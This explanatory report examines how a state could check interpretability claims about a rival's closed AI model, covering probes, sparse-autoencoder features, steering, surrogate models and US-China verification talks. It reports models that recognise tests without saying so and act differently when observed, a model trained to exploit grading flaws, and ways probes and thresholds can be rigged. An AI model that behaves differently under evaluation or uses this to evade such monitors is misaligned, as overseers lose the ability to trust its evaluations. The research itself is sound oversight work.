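# Checking interpretability findings on a rival state's AI model without access to its weights

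## What is being checked, and why the weights are withheld

An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside an AI model while it computes, rather than about what it writes. A researcher might report that a language model has an internal signal marking certain conversations as tests, even when its replies don't mention a test. Such findings matter for safety because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass examinations of its behaviour. They may also matter for diplomacy if governments start making promises to each other about what their AI systems are like.

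Researchers normally need the model itself to do this work, but no government is likely to give its most capable model to its main rival. This report calls the state whose developer holds the model the host state, and the state that wants to check a finding about that model the inspecting state. No inspecting state is publicly known to have carried out such a check on a rival. The evidence about how one might go comes from pilot projects, security research, experiments on openly published models and the history of arms control, none of which is quite the same as checking a rival's model.

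### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A language model consists of a fixed recipe for calculation and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the recipe uses. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so the whole product of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars fits on a portable hard drive.

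Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from its weights and a given input. The model splits text into pieces called tokens, roughly a word each, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand long. For example, partway through processing "The capital of France is", the activations at the last word may already contain enough information to predict "Paris". Below, *h* denotes one such list and *d* its length.

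A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each of the *d* activations by its own coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score *w·h + b*. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, then fits *w* and *b* so that the score is high for the deceptive ones. The fit will use any difference that separates the two sets, so if the deceptive answers are also longer, the probe may detect length instead of deception.

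A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit learned by a second network, that researchers take to represent a concept. If the direction is a vector *v* of length one, the feature's strength at a given token is *v·h*, where *h* is the activation at that token. For example, a feature for a famous bridge would be strong wherever the text is about that bridge, in English or Chinese.

Steering means changing the activations in mid-computation and watching how the model's behaviour changes. The researcher can add a multiple of the direction, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, or remove it, so that *h* becomes *h − (v·h)v*. For example, the researcher might remove the direction associated with tests and see whether the model starts to misbehave. An accurate probe shows only that some information is present in the activations, but a change in behaviour after steering suggests that the model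 uses it.

How much of this an outsider can do depends on their access. With black-box access, the outsider can send prompts and read replies but cannot run probes. With white-box access, the outsider sees everything, including the weights, and can probe, steer or retrain the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing one layer's activations on a set of agreed prompts, or seeing only the score of a probe that the host runs for the outsider. The host has to grant more access for steering than for probing, because the outsider must change the model's computation as well as read from it.

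Black-box access cannot settle a claim about a model's internals, and a host state will not give a rival's staff white-box access, so a workable check needs some form of grey-box access. However, code can have more access to the model than the people who wrote it if it runs inside a sealed machine that lets only a short answer out, and several proposed arrangements depend on this difference in access.

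### Why a host state keeps the weights to itself

A state that obtains a model's weights needs only suitable chips and some engineering to gain a capability that the host used data, computing power and years of research to develop. Most stolen technology takes much more work to use. A state that obtains the plans of a jet engine, for example, still has to learn to make the alloys and build the factory. A state with the weights can also retrain its copy to remove refusals and other safeguards, which takes very little computing power compared with the original training. And it can search the copy in private, for as long as it likes, for inputs that make the model fail, which should worry a host whose own agencies rely on the same model.

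If a single lapse during an inspection let a rival copy the weights, the host could not undo it. The host can change a leaked password, but a copied weights file keeps working, and the host has no way to confirm that the rival has deleted every copy.

Partial access also carries a risk, because a model's internals reveal its architecture. The length of an activation list reveals the model's width, and the number of layers that can be tapped reveals its depth. Many large models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the routing pattern shows how many there are. Even a linear probe reveals the width, since *w* has exactly *d* coefficients. A rival could use these details to estimate what the model costs to train and run, or to copy design choices that the host found by expensive trial and error.

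Public evidence that governments reason this way is indirect, because officials tend to talk about leads and access and seldom about weights. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had been discussing curbs on overseas access to the country's most capable models. Two Chinese ministries have since proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), they cited the risk that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly. It is unclear whether the 23 technologies include weights.

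Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and according to Quartz, Xi Jinping has presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Where the weights are public, the inspecting state can download them and do the whole analysis itself. The problem arises with closed models. If Beijing adopts the curbs it has been discussing, more of the best Chinese models will be closed, as the leading American ones already are.

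### When a state would want a check

Suppose the host announces that it has looked inside its new model and found no sign of hidden deception, and the inspecting state does not believe it. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a short policy brief, states that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace external oversight and verification, and rivals trust each other less than a regulator trusts a company. The host benefits from a clean result, and could get one by presenting a tamer model than the one it uses, picking prompts that do not trigger the probe, or using a bad probe. A bad probe is hard to catch because a broken probe and a harmless model both produce a negative result. A clean result is therefore useful only if there is separate evidence that the probe would have detected real deception.

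Suppose the host reports that its newest model conceals its aims, and proposes that both countries slow down. Its rival may suspect an honest mistake or a pretext for holding back a competitor. The inspecting state could also make the accusation, with a view to imposing sanctions, and the host would then want to show that the finding is wrong. In either case, the party raising the alarm has a motive to exaggerate. It could set the probe's threshold so low that ordinary conversations trigger it. If that party is the host, it could even train a model to appear to conceal its aims.

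So a procedure that guards only against concealment would be of little use when somebody raises an alarm. Misunderstanding is a danger even without bad faith. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, and that one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

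### Three meanings of reproduction

Scientists use "reproduce" for several ways of obtaining a finding again, and these ways differ a good deal in what they would prove to a sceptical government.

The weakest check is to re-run the host's analysis on the same model, with the same prompts and probe, while the inspecting state watches to confirm that the result is the same. This catches invented figures and coding errors. It does not test the choices the host made beforehand, so a rigged probe will produce the same result again. The advantage is that very little has to leave the host's premises.

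A stronger version is to test the host's probe on new data. The inspecting state writes its own prompts, decides in advance which ones should score high, and keeps them from the host until the run. A probe that works only on examples the host selected will do badly. This test can still miss some faults. For example, if a supposed deception probe responds to fictional settings, and the inspecting state's deceptive prompts are also short stories, the probe will pass again.

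The strongest check is to derive a new probe. The inspecting state assembles its own examples, fits its own classifier to the model's activations, and tests whether its scores on fresh inputs agree with those of the host's probe. The coefficients of the two probes need not match, since different directions can carry much the same information. If two teams with opposed interests and separate data reach the same answer, the agreement is hard to attribute to either team's choices. Both could still be wrong in the same way, for instance if each assumed that deception looks the same in a staged scenario as in real use. Fitting the new probe requires access to a large number of activations, so either the activations must leave the host or the inspecting state's code must run where they are.

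An agreement that called for "reproducible" results without saying which of these it meant would make a later dispute likely. Public proposals have the same ambiguity. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University site, favours safety assessments based on replicable tests run by third parties. A host could claim to satisfy that by letting a third party merely run the host's own analysis.

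### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The present talks date from May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in September that a first session had taken place during trade consultations in the United States.

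Later that week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both also describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

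In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing as a subject, EconoTimes noted a week later, and neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have published an account of a November session by early December.

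The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

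None of the published terms lets either state inspect the inside of the other's models. A government that receives an alert through the channel has no agreed way to check it. The exchange of testing practices comes closest, since it makes it easier for the two states to agree on what a test result means, but it gives neither state access to the other's models. Some analysts never expected more than this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written before the September agreement, discusses industry analyst Paul Triolo's view that the dialogue would not be about arms control but could set up a mechanism for managing crises. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, thought that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

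Researchers outside government have gone further, though mostly on a different problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt to dangerous AI development under a coalition led by the United States and China, and make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Their agreement would restrict the scale of training and certain kinds of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and singles out the regulation of AI development and deployment in data centres. Evidence about chips and computing power helps a great deal in checking such rules, but it would not show whether a particular model carries a hidden signal that it is being tested. IFP, a Washington think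 tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least raise the subject.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the most relevant document so far. Its twelve authors include both Chinese and Western scholars. They examine how the goals of AI governance can be turned into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, oversight would include on-site inspectors, proof would include cryptographic proofs, and infrastructure would include secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer. The paper binds neither government, and its abstract covers governance claims in general without mentioning model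 internals. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

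## Stating the finding as a claim that another state can test

Published interpretability findings are usually too vague to check. For example, the claim that "the model can often tell a test from real use" doesn't specify which version of the model, how often, out of how many cases, or what counts as telling. Colleagues in one laboratory can settle these questions as they work, but rival governments have to write down the answers before the test, because afterwards each will favour the interpretation that suits it.

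### One finding, several percentages

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a finding of this kind in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated auditor had held many conversations with the model, and the company wanted to know how often the model registered that it was being tested without saying so. An AI grader first removed transcripts whose scenario brought up evaluation or monitoring. For each remaining turn, Anthropic took the activation at the colon just before the model's reply and fed it to an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns activations into short descriptions. A grader then searched the descriptions for signs of awareness, such as a remark that the conversation looks like a simulated safety evaluation.

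The grader found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness of some kind in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes that transcribes the card's pie chart, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% unspoken only, 0.8% spoken only and 0.3% both. Outsiders quote the 6.5% and 0.8%, for example in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, which includes the 0.3% where awareness was both spoken and unspoken.

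All of these percentages are shares of turns. Anthropic found no unspoken awareness in 71.3% of conversations as the model sees them, so about 29% contained some. A majority of full investigations also contained some, although the company warns that debriefings late in an investigation may inflate that count. Depending on the unit counted, the same measurements support "6.5%", "29%" or "more than half", so two governments could disagree about the figure without either having made a mistake. They could also disagree about the ambiguous turns, because counting those as aware would more than double the 6.5%.

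As a control, Anthropic also ran the method on 465 transcripts of its own staff's real coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns in total. It flagged seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, which suggests few false alarms in routine coding. The company notes that the rate of spurious awareness could be higher in real, higher-stakes situations, which resemble the audits more closely.

A second figure, 16%, from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), often appears beside the 6.5%. It is for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test in those transcripts. The corresponding figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems, and under 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

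*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind these numbers. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. To measure awareness, the researchers drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the descriptions of their activations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did.

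Under that rule, if the method wrongly flags a single description with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a transcript with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^50. An error rate of 0.1% per description becomes 4.9% per transcript, and 1% becomes 39%. The researchers checked their grader by hand on 186 descriptions and agreed with it on 97%. Their method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they took that 4% as an approximate noise floor.

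Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and say their percentages are good for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often the model believes it is in a test. They ran these measurements on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The 16% and 6.5% figures therefore differ in model, unit and counting rule, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

### A linear probe from start to finish

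A verbalizer is a full-sized language model that writes hundreds of tokens about each activation and sometimes invents details. A linear probe is much simpler. Two rivals can specify one completely by writing down the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* in the score *s = w·h + b*.

The usual way to find *w* starts with pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs. The prompts in each pair set the same task in a similar style and at a similar length, but one frames it as a user's request and the other as part of a benchmark or test. The study kept these pairs separate from the four datasets on which it later evaluated the probe.

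The researcher runs all the prompts through the model, records the activation at one layer and one position, and averages each group. If *μ₁* is the average for the test prompts and *μ₀* the average for the ordinary ones, then

*w = μ₁ − μ₀* and *b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2*.

This choice of *b* makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with *μ₁* = (3, 1) and *μ₀* = (1, 2). Then *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −2.5. A new activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which puts it on the test side. A researcher can also use a fitting procedure such as logistic regression to find the *w* and *b* that best separate the examples. This often separates them better than using the averages, but it can more easily fit accidental patterns in the data.

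Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold *t*, and the probe flags an activation when *s > t*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Papers often report a single number instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

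A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the threshold used in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A host could therefore truthfully report an AUROC of 0.98 for a probe that misses four cases in five at the threshold it uses. An agreement should specify the threshold and the probe's false-positive and false-negative rates at that threshold.

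### What the two sides must fix beforehand

Prompt wording can decide the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of framing a task as a test and six ways of framing it as ordinary use, and built a probe direction from each of the 36 combinations. The task text was identical to the byte. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction), while two from different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

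Changing the framing of ordinary use reversed the correlation between probe score and model size on four Qwen2.5 models, from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding framings improved the comparison a good deal, but adding test items barely helped. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variance in performance.

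If the inspecting state only tests the host's probe on new data, the host can hand over *w* and *b*, and the wording of the original prompts matters less. If the inspecting state derives a new probe, the two sides should agree on several prompt framings in advance. Otherwise two honest teams could find quite different directions and accuse each other of cheating.

The format of the prompts can also distort the result. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary requests to look like benchmark questions, for example as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on pairs that broke the link between format and purpose reduced this error to 7.2%. If an agreement doesn't specify the format, the host could raise or lower the share of prompts flagged as tests without changing the model.

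The claim should also specify the layer and the token position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned that motive, but descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. In their blackmail scenario, even tokens right next to an explicit remark about being in a test had descriptions that showed no sign of that awareness. A host that tries every layer and position and reports the best result is also more likely to find an impressive probe by chance.

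There are also choices that researchers seldom write down. Noël tried 12 ways of implementing one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in, for example, whether they skipped blank tokens when averaging, whether they cut off long prompts, and which invisible character ended a line of text. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single factor he measured. The safest remedy is to agree on the program itself, not just on a description of the method.

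The agreement should specify numerical precision because rounding can make the same model produce slightly different activations with 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, or on chips that add numbers in a different order. On a fixed transcript, this changes the result only if a score is close to the threshold, but when the model writes new text, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in one toy experiment Claude's choice between odd and even numbers varied with such numerical details, and they could not replicate the result through Anthropic's public interface. Testing on fixed transcripts with an agreed tolerance for rounding avoids most of these problems.

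Test data are the hardest item, because measuring a true positive rate requires examples with known correct answers, and nobody can look up whether an ordinary model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To get labelled examples, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Using the sign as the label, they tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods on activations from before the sign appeared, and none recovered the label reliably.

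They had built those tools on the original model, without knowledge of the sign, which is a fair imitation of an inspector's position. The result is a warning that good error rates on staged examples may not carry over to unspoken awareness. (Whether a probe measures the concept it is named for is a further question.)

Finally, before anyone sees the data, both sides have to agree on the pass mark, the range of results they will accept as confirming the claim.

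### When the finding is a feature

Many interpretability findings concern a learned feature instead of a probe. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the list a dictionary. The network first computes a strength for every feature,

*z = σ(W₁h + b₁)*,

where *σ* sets most of the strengths to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ = W₂z + b₂*. Training adjusts the matrices so that *ĥ* stays close to *h*. Each column of *W₂* is one feature's direction. In the common TopK version, *σ* keeps the *k* largest strengths and discards the rest.

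Nobody tells the network which concepts to find, so the features it learns depend on how training went. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each on one part of the open model Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries differed only in their seed, the random numbers from which training starts, but shared only 30% of their features.

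Later work shows how much that share depends on the settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the small model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. This threshold is loose, since it accepts directions about 45 degrees apart. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, but a smaller group almost never did.

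The number of features active at once strongly affects how many are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used the same cosine rule and three seeds, and found 64% of features stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Many features in the *k* = 256 dictionary never became properly active, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

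Larger dictionaries also reproduce less well. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% in one of 32,768. Training on less data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on the open model Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data still reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is no evidence that another team would find the same features.

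This probably does not invalidate claims about features, because the unstable features seem to be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

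A host can therefore strengthen its claim by retraining the dictionary several times and choosing a feature that recurs across the runs. If repeated retraining is impractical, the host may be able to estimate a feature's stability from a single run. Lim and colleagues did this using six statistics, with an AUROC of 0.87, though only on small models.

Features with political content have passed this kind of test. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compared open American and Chinese models, looking for features that only one of them had. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in five runs out of five, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four out of five. Either government might plausibly make such an allegation about the other's model. The other side could test a claim in the form "a new dictionary trained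 with these settings will contain such a feature at least four times in five."

A claim that a model lacks a feature is much weaker than a claim that it has one, because the dictionary used in the search may have been too small to include the feature. Verbalizer descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview was reasoning about a grader in one training episode. Anthropic found no corresponding feature in its dictionary, but suspected that the dictionary was too small.

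### When the finding is a steering result

A claim that the model uses the information in its activations needs a steering experiment. Anthropic ran one on an early version of Mythos Preview. It used contrasting prompts to build three directions: one for recognising a test, one for sensing that someone is monitoring the output, and one for behaving differently when observed. It suppressed each direction at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that did not start to garble the model's text.

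Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and stated awareness of being tested fell. Cooperation with human misuse changed most, while obedience to harmful system prompts and deception of users changed less. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two older, unsteered Claude models.

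Pushing a model's activations in any direction might disturb its behaviour, so Anthropic also suppressed directions with no relevant meaning, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing these had modest or insignificant effects. Without that control, the experiment would provide little evidence about test awareness in particular.

To make a steering claim testable, researchers have to specify the directions, layers, steering strength, control directions, scenarios and grading method, along with the expected difference in effect between the real and control directions. The test also needs many conversations because the model's responses vary from run to run. Detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 5% to 7% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,200 conversations in each group.

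The inspecting state also needs somebody to intervene in the model for it. Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators "steerable endpoints", which let evaluators apply the developer's own steering to the model. A less intrusive option is to edit the model's written reasoning. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed remarks about evaluation from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This method cannot test a claim that the model is aware of being evaluated when it has not put that awareness into words.

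### The running example

The calculations in the rest of this report use one invented case. The host has a model with 1 trillion weights and claims that it shows unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of a set of transcripts. The percentage is Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, obtained with a verbalizer, but the host in this case uses a linear probe. Anthropic also built a linear probe for this purpose and found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The error rates below are therefore assumptions, and they are probably optimistic.

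| Item | What the two states agree |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 trillion weights of 8 bits each (1 terabyte), 100 layers, width 16,384 |
| Transcripts | 10,000, each with 1,000 tokens and one reply; no prompt announces a test and no reply mentions one |
| Reading | Layer 60, last token before the reply, activations in 16-bit numbers |
| Probe | 16,384 coefficients and one constant |
| Error rates at the agreed threshold | TPR 80%, FPR 5% |
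| Claim | Unspoken awareness in 6.5% of transcripts |
| Pass mark | Corrected rate between 4.5% and 8.5% |

With one reply per transcript, turns and conversations coincide, which removes the ambiguity between 6.5% and 29%.

The probe will not flag 6.5% of the transcripts, even if the claim is exactly right. Of the 10,000, 650 are real cases, and the probe catches 80% of them, or 520. It also flags 5% of the other 9,350, which is about 468. That makes about 988 flags, or 9.9%, and nearly half of them are false alarms. In general, if *p* is the true rate,

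*flagged = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)*.

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*.

Here that is (9.875% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 6.5%. An inspector who skipped this step would report 9.9% and conclude that the host had understated the problem by a third.

If the transcripts are a random sample from a larger pool, the sampling error is about 0.8 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The error rates are also estimates, and measuring them on 10,000 transcripts known to be ordinary and 500 known to be real cases raises the total uncertainty to about one point. The pass mark allows a margin of twice that, and a model with a true rate of 10% would still almost always fail.

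The 6.5% figure applies to one pool of transcripts. If the inspecting state writes its own, it has no reason to expect the same figure, because some scenarios look much more like tests than others. The probe's error rates should carry over to new transcripts of the same general kind, so the claim to test on those is that the probe catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

If the host had based its claim on a feature, the specification would be far larger. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary with 16 features for every number in the activation. At that ratio, the dictionary here would have 262,144 features and about 8.6 billion coefficients. In the TopK version, the inspecting state would need nearly half of those coefficients to check even one feature, because whether a feature is active depends on how strongly all the others respond. Training a new dictionary would also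 take more text. The 10,000 transcripts contain 10 million tokens, close to the low end of the range over which Ghosh and colleagues saw matches rise from 2% to 29%.

A dishonest party would most like to control the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose the probe flags 9.9% of transcripts and the true FPR is 5%. A host that wants a clean result can claim an FPR of 9%, which lowers the corrected rate to 1.2%, while a party that wants to raise an alarm can claim 1%, which raises the corrected rate to 11.2%. Neither has to change the model, the probe or the transcripts. The inspecting state should therefore measure the FPR itself, on ordinary transcripts that the host has not chosen.

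## What the inspecting state can check on its own

The inspecting state can run some checks without the host's agreement. It can look for the same finding in a surrogate, an open model that it studies in place of the host's closed one. It can also predict how the host's model would behave if the finding were true, and test for that behaviour through the public interface.

### Studying a similar open model

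A surrogate can make a claim about a closed model more or less plausible. For example, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluation also became active more often. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis on Claude, but they can try something similar on Olmo 3, a family of models with public copies from several stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models. The probe's performance improved greatly after the first round of fine-tuning and then levelled off. This makes Anthropic's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in Claude.

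The layers where a probe works vary a lot from model to model. The same study found a layer where the probe worked in each of six open models, but in one, Nemotron3-49B, it worked well in the earliest layers and fell to about chance after that. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth at which awareness appears also shifts with a model's size. A surrogate is therefore a poor guide to whether layer 60 is the right layer to probe in the host's model.

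*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one model can stand in for another. The study compared eleven models: four Llama, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini. In the main test, each model read 3,270 short passages and answered a true-or-false question about each. The researchers compared the models' predictions, which parts of the text drove those predictions, and, for the open models, what happened inside them.

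They measured predictions by log-odds, *ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)*. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final activations *z* by that word's vector *u*, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of each probability differs from the word's score by an unknown amount that is the same for every word. Subtraction cancels this amount, so *ℓ = z·(u_true − u_false)*. An outsider who sees both probabilities therefore learns one exact fact about the model's internals without having the weights.

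To find out which sentences influenced an answer, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, *ℓ*, of the model answering "true". Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, so *ℓ* is about 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, *ℓ* falls to 0.4, and the sentence gets an attribution of 1.8. Two models agree on attributions if deleting the same sentences changes *ℓ* by similar amounts in both.

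The table shows the median agreement between pairs of models as a squared correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Prompts compared | Agreement in predictions | Agreement in attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
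| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all prompts, the models agree on the answer much more than on what drives it. The attribution score of 0.451 is well above the 0.175 the researchers got by shuffling the attributions, but far below the 0.913 or more they got by repeating the measurement. An earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded in its abstract that agreement in predictions substantially overstates agreement in behaviour.

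In the lower rows, most of the gap disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses where both models are right. Two competent models will both give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", which alone produces a strong correlation. The warning still applies to anyone who picks a surrogate because its answers match the host's, since that comparison normally pools all the questions.

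The internal comparisons could also mislead an inspector. Attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each earlier token, were very similar across the open models (median 0.904), as was the size of the internal change after a deletion (0.843). But agreement on how far that change pointed towards one answer or the other was only 0.201, and one model's attention patterns explained about 0.2% of the variance in another's attributions.

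A surrogate does better on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o's answers. On the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence with the most words in common was right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Using only the prompts where Qwen was more confident of its answer did not improve its success rate.

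The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not reveal probabilities, so an inspecting state could not use this method to measure how good its surrogate for those models was. The study also deals with questions that have a few fixed answers and leaves features and steering directions to later work, so it gives no figure for a claim about unspoken awareness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a shrinking gap in ability between open and closed models, at least in hacking, but similar ability would not make their internals similar.

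### Why a probe does not fit another model

The inspecting state cannot build a probe on an open model and use it unchanged on the host's, or test the host's probe unchanged on an open model. The host's probe in the running example has 16,384 coefficients, so on a surrogate with 8,192 activations per token, half of them would have no activation to multiply. Even if the sizes match, the 500th activation in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in another, because training arranges activations differently in each model.

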